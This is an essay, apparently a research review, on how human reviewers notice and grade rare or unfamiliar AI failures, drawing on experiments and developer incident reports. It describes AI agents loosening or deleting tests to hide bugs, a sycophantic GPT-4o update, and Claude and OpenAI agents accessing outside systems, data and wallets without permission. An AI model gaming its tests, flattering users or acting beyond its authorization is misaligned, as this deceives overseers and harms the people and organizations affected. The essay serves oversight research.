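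Recognizing AI text is also a different skill from recognizing an AI failure. Someone could be excellent at detecting ChatGPT's style and still accept an invented fact. Participants in the experiment also didn't rate how serious anything was.

### Fifty thousand transcripts, two failures

A reviewer's total number of cases may be the wrong measure of practice. The surgical studies measured volume separately for each kind of operation, so a hospital's hip replacements did not count as practice for pancreatic surgery. Mammography studies usually count all the images a radiologist reads, nearly all of which show no cancer. A radiologist in England who reads 5,000 cases a year finds about 38 cancers, and some types of cancer will account for only a few of those.

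Even studies of one type of target tend to measure the total number of cases people handle. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Experience, Breast Density and Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists had to review more than 150 cases a week to catch 80 percent of malignant calcifications, which are calcium deposits associated with cancer. We can't tell whether they learned from the calcifications or from the other cases they reviewed.

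To separate the effects of total cases judged and targets met, researchers would need to compare people who had judged the same number of cases but met different numbers of targets. The comparison between bar staff and security staff comes closest, if bar staff really do meet more fake IDs, and it found no advantage for the bar staff. But neither group would usually learn about the impostors it had accepted. The heavy users of ChatGPT did know what they had been reading, and they became very accurate. So the number of cases someone has seen and known to be targets is probably a better guide than total volume to whether they will catch the next one. Total volume seems more useful for learning what harmless cases look like.

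Suppose a reviewer has read 50,000 transcripts and has only twice noticed an agent loosening a test to hide a bug. Having read so much sound work, she probably knows many legitimate reasons to change a test and raises few false alarms. But she has had little more practice with this failure than a newcomer. If both agents widened a tolerance, she may not recognize the same failure when an agent deletes the test instead. The two cases may also have been years apart, and skills can fade in that time.

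She may have met the failure more often than she thinks. If she notices one in five, her 50,000 transcripts probably contained about ten, and she filed eight as sound work. Even if she never missed one, two cases in 50,000 are consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 200,000. Two cases are also a weak test of her skill, because someone who catches only 40 percent of these failures has a 16 percent chance of catching both.

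None of this evidence shows how seriously she would take a third case. The surgical studies counted deaths, and the others counted right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether experience makes people more or less lenient.

An employer could track how many confirmed failures of each kind every reviewer has seen, as well as how many transcripts they have read. A reviewer who has read only 2,000 transcripts but studied 40 confirmed cases of test tampering might be a better choice for finding the next one than a veteran who has read more transcripts but seen fewer such cases. The veteran might still be better at recognizing when a suspicious-looking edit is harmless.

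## Do people grade unfamiliar AI mistakes mildly or harshly?

Two reviewers can both spot a loosened test and still disagree about how bad it is. To study that disagreement, researchers need mistakes that everyone will notice, so that raters can differ only on severity. In the experiment closest to AI oversight, people gave the lowest ratings to mistakes a human would hardly ever make. This is evidence against the simple claim that people are lenient towards anything unfamiliar, though other studies suggest that some unfamiliar failures are graded mildly.

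### Missing a person in plain sight

Self-driving trains need software that detects people near the tracks. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) simulated an audit of such software with 33 laypeople. They watched 48 sequences of ten photographs of railway tracks, in which red patches marked everyone the AI had supposedly detected. Müller designed the patches by hand, without a real AI, to control exactly which mistakes appeared. After each sequence, participants rated the AI's performance on a slider from 0 to 100.

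In a third of the sequences, the AI found everyone, and the average rating was 95.0. In another third, it made mistakes a human might also make, missing people who were hard to see or recognize, for example because they were tiny, partly hidden or in an odd posture. The average rating for these was 66.2. In the remaining third, the AI missed people in plain sight, and the average was 53.9.

Participants penalized less humanlike mistakes more, but most of the penalty was for missing anyone at all. Missing anyone lowered ratings by 29 points, and missing someone obvious lowered them by only another 12. Even when the missed people were barely visible, ratings were only around 70.

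How inhuman the mistake looked may not explain all 12 points. People who were hard to see tended to be farther away, so the train had more time to brake. The AI also tended to miss these people early in a sequence and find them later, whereas it often lost people in plain sight after detecting them. Many participants complained about this in their written explanations.

An earlier experiment that Müller cites found a similar reaction in people using a detection aid. When the aid failed on images that looked easy, they trusted it less and underestimated its reliability. They also disagreed with it more on difficult images, and did worse overall as a result.

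One explanation is that people judge what a machine can see by what they can see themselves. If a colleague misses someone standing in the open, they probably weren't looking, and we would expect them to also miss people in the shadows. This inference can be wrong for software, because an image that is easy for a person may be hard for a machine. Similarly, a reviewer who catches an agent reporting results from a nonexistent tool may conclude that nothing in its report is reliable.

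Müller did not vary how familiar the mistakes were. The participants had probably never audited a person detector, so both kinds of miss would have been new to them. They could see what had gone wrong just by knowing what a person looks like.

### Danger the detector could not judge

Before the experiment, a video told participants that the AI could not assess risk and that its only job was to detect people. Their ratings still depended heavily on how much danger the missed person was in:

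| Position of the missed person | Hard to see | In plain sight |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, less than 40 m away | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| In the train's path, farther away | 56.9–62.3 | 45.7 |
| Outside the train's path, less than 40 m away | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| Outside the train's path, farther away | 76.5–81.9 | 66.9 |

The best and worst ratings for missing hard-to-see people differ by about 46 points, much more than the 12 points for missing someone obvious. When someone was right in front of the train, participants rated missing a hard-to-see person lower on average than missing one in plain sight. Müller analyzed the two kinds of miss separately and did not test this difference, and individual ratings varied widely, so it may be due to chance. But it suggests that participants cared more about whether someone could die than about how odd the mistake was.

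Whether these ratings were too harsh depends on the standard. For judging how well the AI detects people, a missed person's position shouldn't matter, so participants were either too harsh about people on the tracks or too lenient about people far away. For judging whether the train is safe, position matters a great deal. People who review AI agents face the same ambiguity when a company asks them to rate "severity" without saying whether it means how badly the agent behaved or how much harm could have followed.

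Some strange mistakes got mild ratings. In a second experiment with 33 new participants, the AI sometimes mistook an object for a person. Some of these objects, such as posters of people, were easy to confuse with real people, but others were railway equipment. Sequences with these false alarms had an average rating of 78.8, compared with 65.3 for sequences in which the AI missed a hard-to-see person. The two kinds of mistake got similar ratings when the object or person was at least 40 meters away and outside the train's path. Participants seem to have rated false alarms mildly because an unnecessary stop rarely hurts anyone.

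The experiments also provide a small test of the shifting scale, the idea that seeing worse cases makes a given case seem milder. Hard-to-see misses averaged 66.2 when the other mistakes were worse and 65.3 when they were less serious, so the severity of the other mistakes made almost no difference. In a third experiment, where some sequences contained a false alarm as well as a miss, the average for a miss alone was somewhat higher, at 71.5. Müller doesn't take this as evidence that the other mistakes mattered. However, each group spent at most two and a half hours on the task, which is very different from spending a month reading about deleted files.

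Adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating by only 6 points, although a false alarm alone lowered it by 16. If people grade transcripts the same way, a reviewer who has already marked an agent down for editing a test may take off little more for the misleading report that follows. Participants were also harsher when they rated a whole sequence than when they rated its images one by one. For people missed in plain sight, the sequence averaged 53.9 and its separate images averaged 69.0. A reviewer who gives one grade to a whole transcript might therefore be stricter than one who grades every step and averages the grades.

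All participants were laypeople. Müller expects AI specialists to pay more attention to what the software can do, and railway staff to pay even more attention to danger.

### Does experience make a harm look worse?

Anyone can understand the harm of a train hitting people, but other harms are harder to appreciate without experience. There is some evidence that people who know a harm well rate it as more serious.

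Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the personal traits, having experienced more toxic behavior online and using social media frequently were the strongest predictors of a high rating.

The effect was small. All the personal traits together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while the content of the requests explained about 27 percent. It is also unclear whether experience caused the effect, since people who are easily upset by what they read might both report more toxicity and see more harm in a request. And the participants rated users' requests, not an AI's responses.

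The content results may be more useful for predicting how reviewers will grade AI failures. People gave higher ratings to requests involving immediate, concrete dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, than to requests involving psychological or social harm. The harm from a loosened software test is abstract and comes later, so even someone who knows about reward hacking might grade that failure mildly.

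*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harms to disabled people and had annotators judge both prompts and a model's answers. Four annotators with disabilities first rated how harmful 175 prompts were. Each gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm that matched their own disability. However, the four also ranked the kinds of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with each favoring a different kind. They differed more in how harshly they rated overall, with median ratings from 2 to 4 out of 5.

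Pairs of annotators judged whether each of 525 answers was harmful and disagreed about 143. A fifth person, who had red-teaming experience but no lived experience of disability, settled these cases and judged 57 (40 percent) harmful. One annotator in each pair had called the disputed answer harmful, so the annotators' rate for these cases was 50 percent. Kim and colleagues say the fifth rater flagged fewer of the subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the harm. But the overall difference is modest and comes from one person's ratings.

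In one of their examples, a user says they feel unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. Many raters might consider a thorough list a good answer. Someone who knows agoraphobia, an anxiety disorder that can keep people at home, will see that the list feeds the user's fear. A rater who misses this has overlooked the failure rather than graded it leniently.

### Having an experience and having it in mind

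In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) ran an experiment to test whether thinking about relevant experience changes people's ratings. They asked 104 people to rate the harm of posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. Each post could pass for an ordinary opinion but borrowed language or arguments from hostile groups.

Before seeing any posts, 60 participants read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town hall meeting over housing for migrants. They then discussed their own connection to the subject with a chatbot, and a language model turned the conversation into a first-person account that they could reread while rating. The other 44 skipped these steps. People who had recalled their experiences gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among those who hadn't. The first group called 17.3 percent of the posts clearly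 harmful, compared with 9.5 percent in the second.

Munir and colleagues recruited half of the participants for relevant experience, such as migrants to rate posts about immigration, and half for lacking it. The two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61). A study of this size could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that having an experience isn't enough if it doesn't come to mind, much as Croskerry argues about doctors' knowledge of diseases.

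The conversation may also have hinted at the answers the researchers wanted. People who have just discussed prejudice with a chatbot may assume they are supposed to find some. Munir and colleagues reply that the ratings became more varied, whereas trying to please the researchers should have made them more alike. This isn't conclusive, because ratings would also spread out if only some people took the hint. A better argument may be that the effect depended on the subject. The average for posts about religion rose from 2.53 to 3.33, while the average for posts about gender barely moved (2.94 to 2.88). A general hint to find harm should have raised both, but only 24 people rated each set of posts.

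Several annotators cited their own unfamiliarity with a way of talking as a reason to think a post was harmless. Someone reviewing an AI's work who has never heard of agents gaming their tests could similarly reason that if the edit were a serious problem, they would have heard of it.

We can't tell whether the higher ratings were more accurate, because the posts had no correct grade. Munir and colleagues chose posts where a person's background should matter most, so the effect on ordinary material is probably smaller. The posts imitated human writing on social media, and none was an AI mistake.

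### Ratings with no opinion behind them

People usually answer a question even when they have no view on it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings developers use to train AI are answers of this kind. They cite a political scientist's work from the 1960s, which found that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In other cases, people with no ready opinion form one on the spot from whatever detail stands out.

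If a rating reflects a settled view, a person should rate the same material similarly each time. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this in existing datasets. One person had rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" three times and given it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also found three pairs of requests in Li and colleagues' data that were worded differently but meant the same thing. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17 percent of cases.

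In the most extreme case, an annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The first version mentioned ignoring alarms, which sounds dangerous to anyone. The second mentioned maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms, which might sound like routine engineering to someone who doesn't know what those mechanisms are for.

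Ratings like these suggest that people will grade unfamiliar technical failures erratically rather than always too mildly. A reviewer who doesn't know why tests matter could grade the invoice agent's mistake mildly if the summary reads "widened the rounding tolerance" and harshly if it reads "changed the test to hide a bug". The students who rated tularemia may also have been guessing.

But annotators with above-average inconsistency were more lenient on average, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. A developer who averages everyone's ratings will therefore treat some requests as safer than the more consistent annotators thought they were.

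Part of the 13-point gap could come from how the study measured inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. A very harsh rater who scores everything above 90 will therefore always look consistent, whether or not they understand the requests. Someone who scores everything below 10 will too, but such people may be less common when many of the requests are questionable.

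An employer could test its own reviewers the same way by showing them two descriptions of one failure, some weeks apart. A grade of 2 out of 10 both times would suggest that a reviewer's standard is too low, while a 2 and then an 8 would suggest that the reviewer doesn't understand what the agent did.

### When nothing went wrong

People judge a decision partly by how it turned out, even when the outcome depended on luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates, along with the results, and asked them to rate the decision-maker's thinking or competence. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the results should not have affected their ratings. But they rated the same decision higher when it turned out well.

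Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues later repeated it with 692 people and a preregistered plan. They found the same effect, according to FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

Near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster, are the most worrying case for oversight. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Such decisions are part of the job at NASA, so this leniency isn't limited to people who know nothing about the field.

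In further experiments, people who learned of earlier near misses made riskier choices than others. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these people were learning from the evidence, since a lucky escape can be a reason to think a danger is smaller than it seemed. Suppose a reviewer thinks loosened tests are equally likely to cause real damage 50 percent of the time or 5 percent of the time. After one loosened test does no damage, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 5 percent rate from 50 to about 66 percent. The expected chance of damage next time then falls from 27.5 to about 20.5 percent. That drop justifies a little less worry, but not treating the edit as sound work.

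Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, asking reviewers how likely an edited test is to cause trouble might not reveal that they have stopped worrying about it.

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. This held for groups with different levels of expertise.

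All these experiments concerned human decisions, storms or accidents. People might be less forgiving of a lucky AI, given how they reacted to the train software, or they might be more forgiving if they see its mistakes as technical glitches. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports comments from people who had rated AI-generated images for safety. Some treated distorted faces as disturbing or as signs of pain, while others called such images merely odd. One annotator mentioned a distorted face but insisted that the image was "not harmful at all".

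### Visible, technical or harmless so far

How severely people grade an unfamiliar failure probably depends on what they can see and understand. The examples in this table are invented, and the grades are predictions based on the studies above.

| Unfamiliar failure | Example | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly visible, with an obvious danger | A hospital's agent orders ten times the normal dose of a drug | Harsh, especially if no human would make the mistake |
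| Hard to understand without technical knowledge | An agent turns off the check that a download comes from a genuine source | Erratic, but mild on average |
| Harmless so far | An agent emails everyone's salaries to the wrong address, and the message bounces | Mild, close to the grade for success |

The first prediction has the most direct support, because people in the train experiments graded what they believed was an AI. The evidence for the other two comes from ratings of requests, social media posts and human decisions.

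Many failures fit more than one row. The photographs in the train experiments showed no collisions, so none of the misses had caused harm yet, but people gave very low ratings when someone was on the tracks. The NASA manager's near miss also ended without a disaster, but people treated it much like a success. Tinsley and colleagues' results suggest this is because a photograph of a person in front of a train makes it easy to imagine what almost happened, while a mission that ends well may look as if it was never in much danger.

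The invoice agent's loosened test is therefore the sort of failure reviewers are most likely to grade too mildly. Understanding it takes some technical knowledge, and nothing bad has happened yet. A reviewer who reads that the tolerance went from zero to five cents has to work out the danger without help from the log. If the log also listed the customers whose wrong invoices would now pass the test, the reviewer could see what had almost happened.

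## Do reviewers notice AI failures that give no outward sign?

People who rated the train software could easily see whom it had missed. Someone who checks an agent's code usually has no such visible sign of failure. If the program runs and the tests pass, even a reviewer with strict standards may never realize there is a failure to rate.

### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each produce six short Python programs with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two of the programs. For another two, it failed automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect: the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants couldn't hand in a program until it passed the checks, so they could hardly overlook the visible failures. For the silent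 defects, they had only a general warning that the checks covered basic functions and could miss things.

In one task, the program had to add up what each club member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so someone who had paid $50 and been fully refunded would still show a balance of $50. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error. A participant had to read the code closely or think to test a charge with an equal refund.

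Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate varied greatly by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Rarity can't explain these misses, because four of every six programs contained a defect. The defects were also fairly familiar, since human programmers often make such mistakes. In ordinary work, where most code is sound, the low-prevalence effect could make people miss even more defects.

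Participants had little idea when they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.12 when they had failed to fix the silent defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Asking reviewers how confident they were would therefore give an employer almost no information about whether they had missed a defect.

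Time spent on a task was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. The successful tasks also had longer stretches without typing, perhaps because people were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably differ between the two groups.

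### What people checked

Most participants did make an effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
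| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Several asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests, which looks like careful reviewing but leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong. One more successful participant noticed that the supplied example had no mixed-case words, tried some, and saw the program fail.

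In five cases, the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it, like the colleague who saw the loosened invoice test and thought nothing of it. Nobody rated how serious the defects were, so we can't judge from this experiment whether participants were lenient. The four people who recognized a defect and still handed it in may have thought it unimportant, or tried to fix it and failed.

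Participants who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the direction is what one would expect. People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably better at catching defects than people who seldom did. Years of checking IDs similarly did not help security staff spot impostors.

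### After people learn that they missed something

Participants saw the results for their first three programs before starting the next three. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. Their checks in the second round were more often relevant to the task, though no more frequent, and they recognized the defect in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

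People saw from the results what they had missed, feedback that transcript reviewers seldom get. Practice with the tasks may also explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so they got better at the tasks without getting better at judging when they had failed.

A visible failure might also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If the difference holds up, a single success is enough to make people relax, and agents that usually succeed will often have this effect on their overseers.

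The experiment took place in a laboratory, where participants wore camera glasses and worked with short programs containing planted defects. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the work mattered. Professionals with a reputation to protect might do better, but they would also face much longer programs.

### Users who don't complain

Companies learn about many failures from their users. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined how often users give any sign that something has gone wrong. They studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to make public in return for free access. By their count, 62,557 of the conversations contained a failure:

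| What the user did | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no open sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Complained, corrected the AI or asked again | 7,632 | 12% |
| Reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

Users who gave no sign of a failure may still have noticed it. In 63 percent of all conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to object. A user who saw that the answer was useless and closed the window is counted the same as one who believed it. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures without a sign falls to 50 percent. The 79 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people overlook failures, but a better estimate of the share a company would never hear about if it waited for complaints.

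The answer also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. Potts and Sudhof read some conversations to work out their categories, but AI models did the labeling. Three models tagged each message for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then labeled whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted, using a summary of the tags but not the conversation itself.

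To test this method, Potts and Sudhof also had GPT-5.4 judge 10,000 of the conversations. The two models agreed in 94 percent of cases when both worked from the summaries and in 86 percent when both read the conversations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84 with the summaries and 0.62 with the conversations. Potts and Sudhof preferred the summaries because of the higher agreement. But two models that read the same summary will tend to agree even when the summary is wrong, and for the tag "factual error" the models' kappa was only 0.49. The labels are good enough to suggest that silent failures are common, but the count of 62,557 could be far from the true number.

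Because the chatbots in these conversations are now very old, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the requests from 2,000 of the one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent for each newer model, and the large majority of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. The design almost guarantees the second result, because the original users never saw the new answers and couldn't have objected to them. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded all the new answers, including its own.

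The kinds of problem also changed. Drifting off topic affected 3.7 percent of the original answers and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while giving the user more than they asked for rose from 17 to 28 percent. A rater who learned the job on the old chatbots would have practiced spotting the first problem, which has nearly vanished, and would have seen the second less often than it now occurs.

Users complained relatively often about software, where they can run the result and see it break. This fits the laboratory experiment, in which people dealt with failures that broke something and missed those that didn't. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for AI models to find unknown failures from how users respond. This method has less evidence to use when the user says nothing.

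### What developers thought at first

Some developers who review their own systems have published both their first judgment of a failure and a later one. These cases involve professionals, real consequences and failures that nobody planted.

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer noticed | First judgment | Later judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes GPT-4o flatter its users | April 2025 | Some testers were uneasy before launch | Fit to launch | A mistake to launch |
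| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April 2026 | July 2026 | Closer to an operational failure | Misalignment |
| A Claude model enters outside systems in a fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | No more severe than the other three | Outside review to follow |
| OpenAI agents act without permission in four incidents | June 2026 | Three of them in August or September 2026 | Two of the four "critical" | None yet |

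In the oldest case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update was released despite these problems.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease. By April 27 it was clear that the model was misbehaving,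 and the company began to withdraw the update the next day.

The testers had noticed something without recognizing what it was. They were like a doctor who thinks a patient "looks wrong" but can't name a disease, and who will have trouble persuading a colleague who has seen normal blood tests.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet available. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By then, the company had been able to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

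Less than two months later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic classified the same events as misalignment. It said the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their task when doing so could cause harm. In July, the investigators had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and the models had often written that everything around them was simulated. Researchers later reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its record, with clearer evidence that it was dealing with the real world. Its behavior did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

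Anthropic also changed which incident concerned it most. In July, it considered the Claude Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in impact, because the model had reached a database of a company's live data. In September, it was most worried by Claude Mythos 5's reasoning. Part of the change therefore came from judging incidents by how badly the model behaved instead of how much harm followed.

This may be the clearest published example of leniency as defined here, if the September grade is the better one. The investigators had found the failure and knew what the models had done, but at first they graded it as less serious than they did after a longer look. They were lenient partly because the record contained an excuse. The invoice agent's reviewer could be misled in the same way if the agent had written "this test seems outdated" just before loosening the test.

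Most of the failures OpenAI recently disclosed had at first gone unnoticed. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports for Fortune that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026. The four newest all took place in June, but OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet.

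OpenAI graded the hospital-data case and one in which an agent changed internal systems "critical", so it can't have been lenient about everything it found late. In both the hospital and wallet cases, the agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether they were acting ethically or had permission. A person who read those records in June would have had a strong hint of the problem. An automated grader assessed the hospital agent's answers at the time but did not consistently treat the behavior as a problem.

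### Was unfamiliarity to blame?

Developers' own accounts mostly suggest that these failures were already familiar to them, which counts against unfamiliarity as the reason their responses were slow or mild. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged it. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports and wrote that the incidents did not represent a new kind of misalignment. OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' posts on the German wiki because they seemed similar to misalignment it had already reported.

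The reviewers may have known less than their companies did. GPT-4o's testers are the most likely example, because they sensed a problem but didn't name it. But OpenAI's account doesn't include what each tester had seen or learned before, so we can't tell whether unfamiliarity kept them from naming it.

Familiarity may sometimes have led to the milder grade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived. The outside researchers who exposed the episode could therefore see how abnormal it was for the site, while people at OpenAI were comparing it with other things their agents had done. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks people have become "numb" to misalignment because they now expect it. That would be another example of the shifting scale,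 but it is one commentator's impression and nobody has measured it.

Missing measurements explain the delays better. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the launch. Since the June incidents, it has extended its monitoring to all traffic from certain kinds of training and testing, which suggests that the earlier monitoring had gaps. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that could have been detected with a measurement nobody had set up. GPT-4o's sycophancy is the second kind.

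If a measurement is missing because nobody thought of the failure, unfamiliarity is the deeper cause. That may well be why Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity test that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended bounds. OpenAI's missing measurement had a different cause. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process. Missing measurements also can't explain Anthropic's mild grade in July, because the investigators had the records.

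Commercial pressure could explain much of what went wrong with GPT-4o. A company benefits when users like its product, and users' liking tipped the decision on GPT-4o. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* treats this as part of a pattern, though its author admits to writing it in an angry afternoon. Training on users' approval helps explain why the model became sycophantic, but not why testers failed to identify the sycophancy. They would have had the same trouble in a company with no interest in profit.

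Calling an incident "operational" also suits a developer, because a configuration mistake is easier to fix than a model's judgment. But Anthropic later voluntarily published a harsher grade, which a company that cared only about its image would have avoided. However, Anthropic had arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, so it might have expected outsiders to reach the harsher grade first.

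Decisions about disclosure reveal even less about how serious a company thought a failure was. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki posts. A company can therefore consider such a failure serious and still not disclose it.

Some of these judgments were also hard to make. If a model attacks a real company while writing that the company is fictional, whether it is misaligned depends partly on whether it believes what it writes. Anthropic had to do reruns and examine the model's internal activity to form a view, and some of that evidence was weak. The July investigators wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so they published within a week of finding them. Calling the events an operational failure was a reasonable first guess based on what they had read, but they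 stated it too confidently.

### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

OpenAI did not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Without that information, we can't judge whether it should have acted on the GPT-4o testers' unease, even though that unease looks like a clear warning in hindsight.

In an invented example, 1 update in 10 has a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 90 percent of those. If they also feel uneasy about half of the good updates, then by Bayes' rule their unease raises the probability of a serious problem from 10 to only 17 percent. If they feel uneasy about 5 percent of the good ones, it rises to 67 percent. The same remark could therefore be a good reason to delay a launch at one company and nearly uninformative at another. The good test results and the favorable user trial would have lowered the probability again.

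Outcome bias can affect anyone who reads such accounts, but it probably played a smaller part in Anthropic's regrading. The company already knew the main harm in July, including how many outside systems one model had affected, and it had changed its analysis of the models' reasoning by September. Near misses have the opposite problem, because people tend to forgive them. A slightly sycophantic update that drew no complaints would have left no published account.

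### Failures that never became cases

Published cases include only failures that somebody eventually found. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents, such as a lawyer's use of court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and classed 19 of them (53 percent) as silent, meaning that no monitor raised an alarm at the time. The share among all failures is probably higher, because silent failures are less likely to become public. Nobody knows how much less likely, but if they were a tenth as likely as the others, there would be 190 silent failures for every 17 others, and 92 percent of all failures would be silent.

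Anthropic made a serious attempt to find incidents it had missed. Its first search left out some records, and staff found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about models that access the internet when they shouldn't, but much less so about other failures, because an agent could quietly loosen a test without leaving any sign of internet access.

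Incidents can also go unpublished after someone has found them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch. The published cases are also skewed towards judgments that changed, because a developer that graded a strange failure correctly on the first day and fixed it before launch would have had little reason to write about how it reached the grade.

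## How should reviewers be trained for failures they rarely meet?

Reviewers seldom find out which failures they missed, but they can practice on cases with known answers before live work or between periods of it. The three people who misjudged the invoice transcript would need different kinds of practice. The woman who overlooked the edited test may have stopped expecting to find anything. The man who excused it couldn't tell cheating from maintenance, and the reviewer who rated it 2 out of 10 needs to see examples of a 2 and a 7. Such practice would not prepare them for a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

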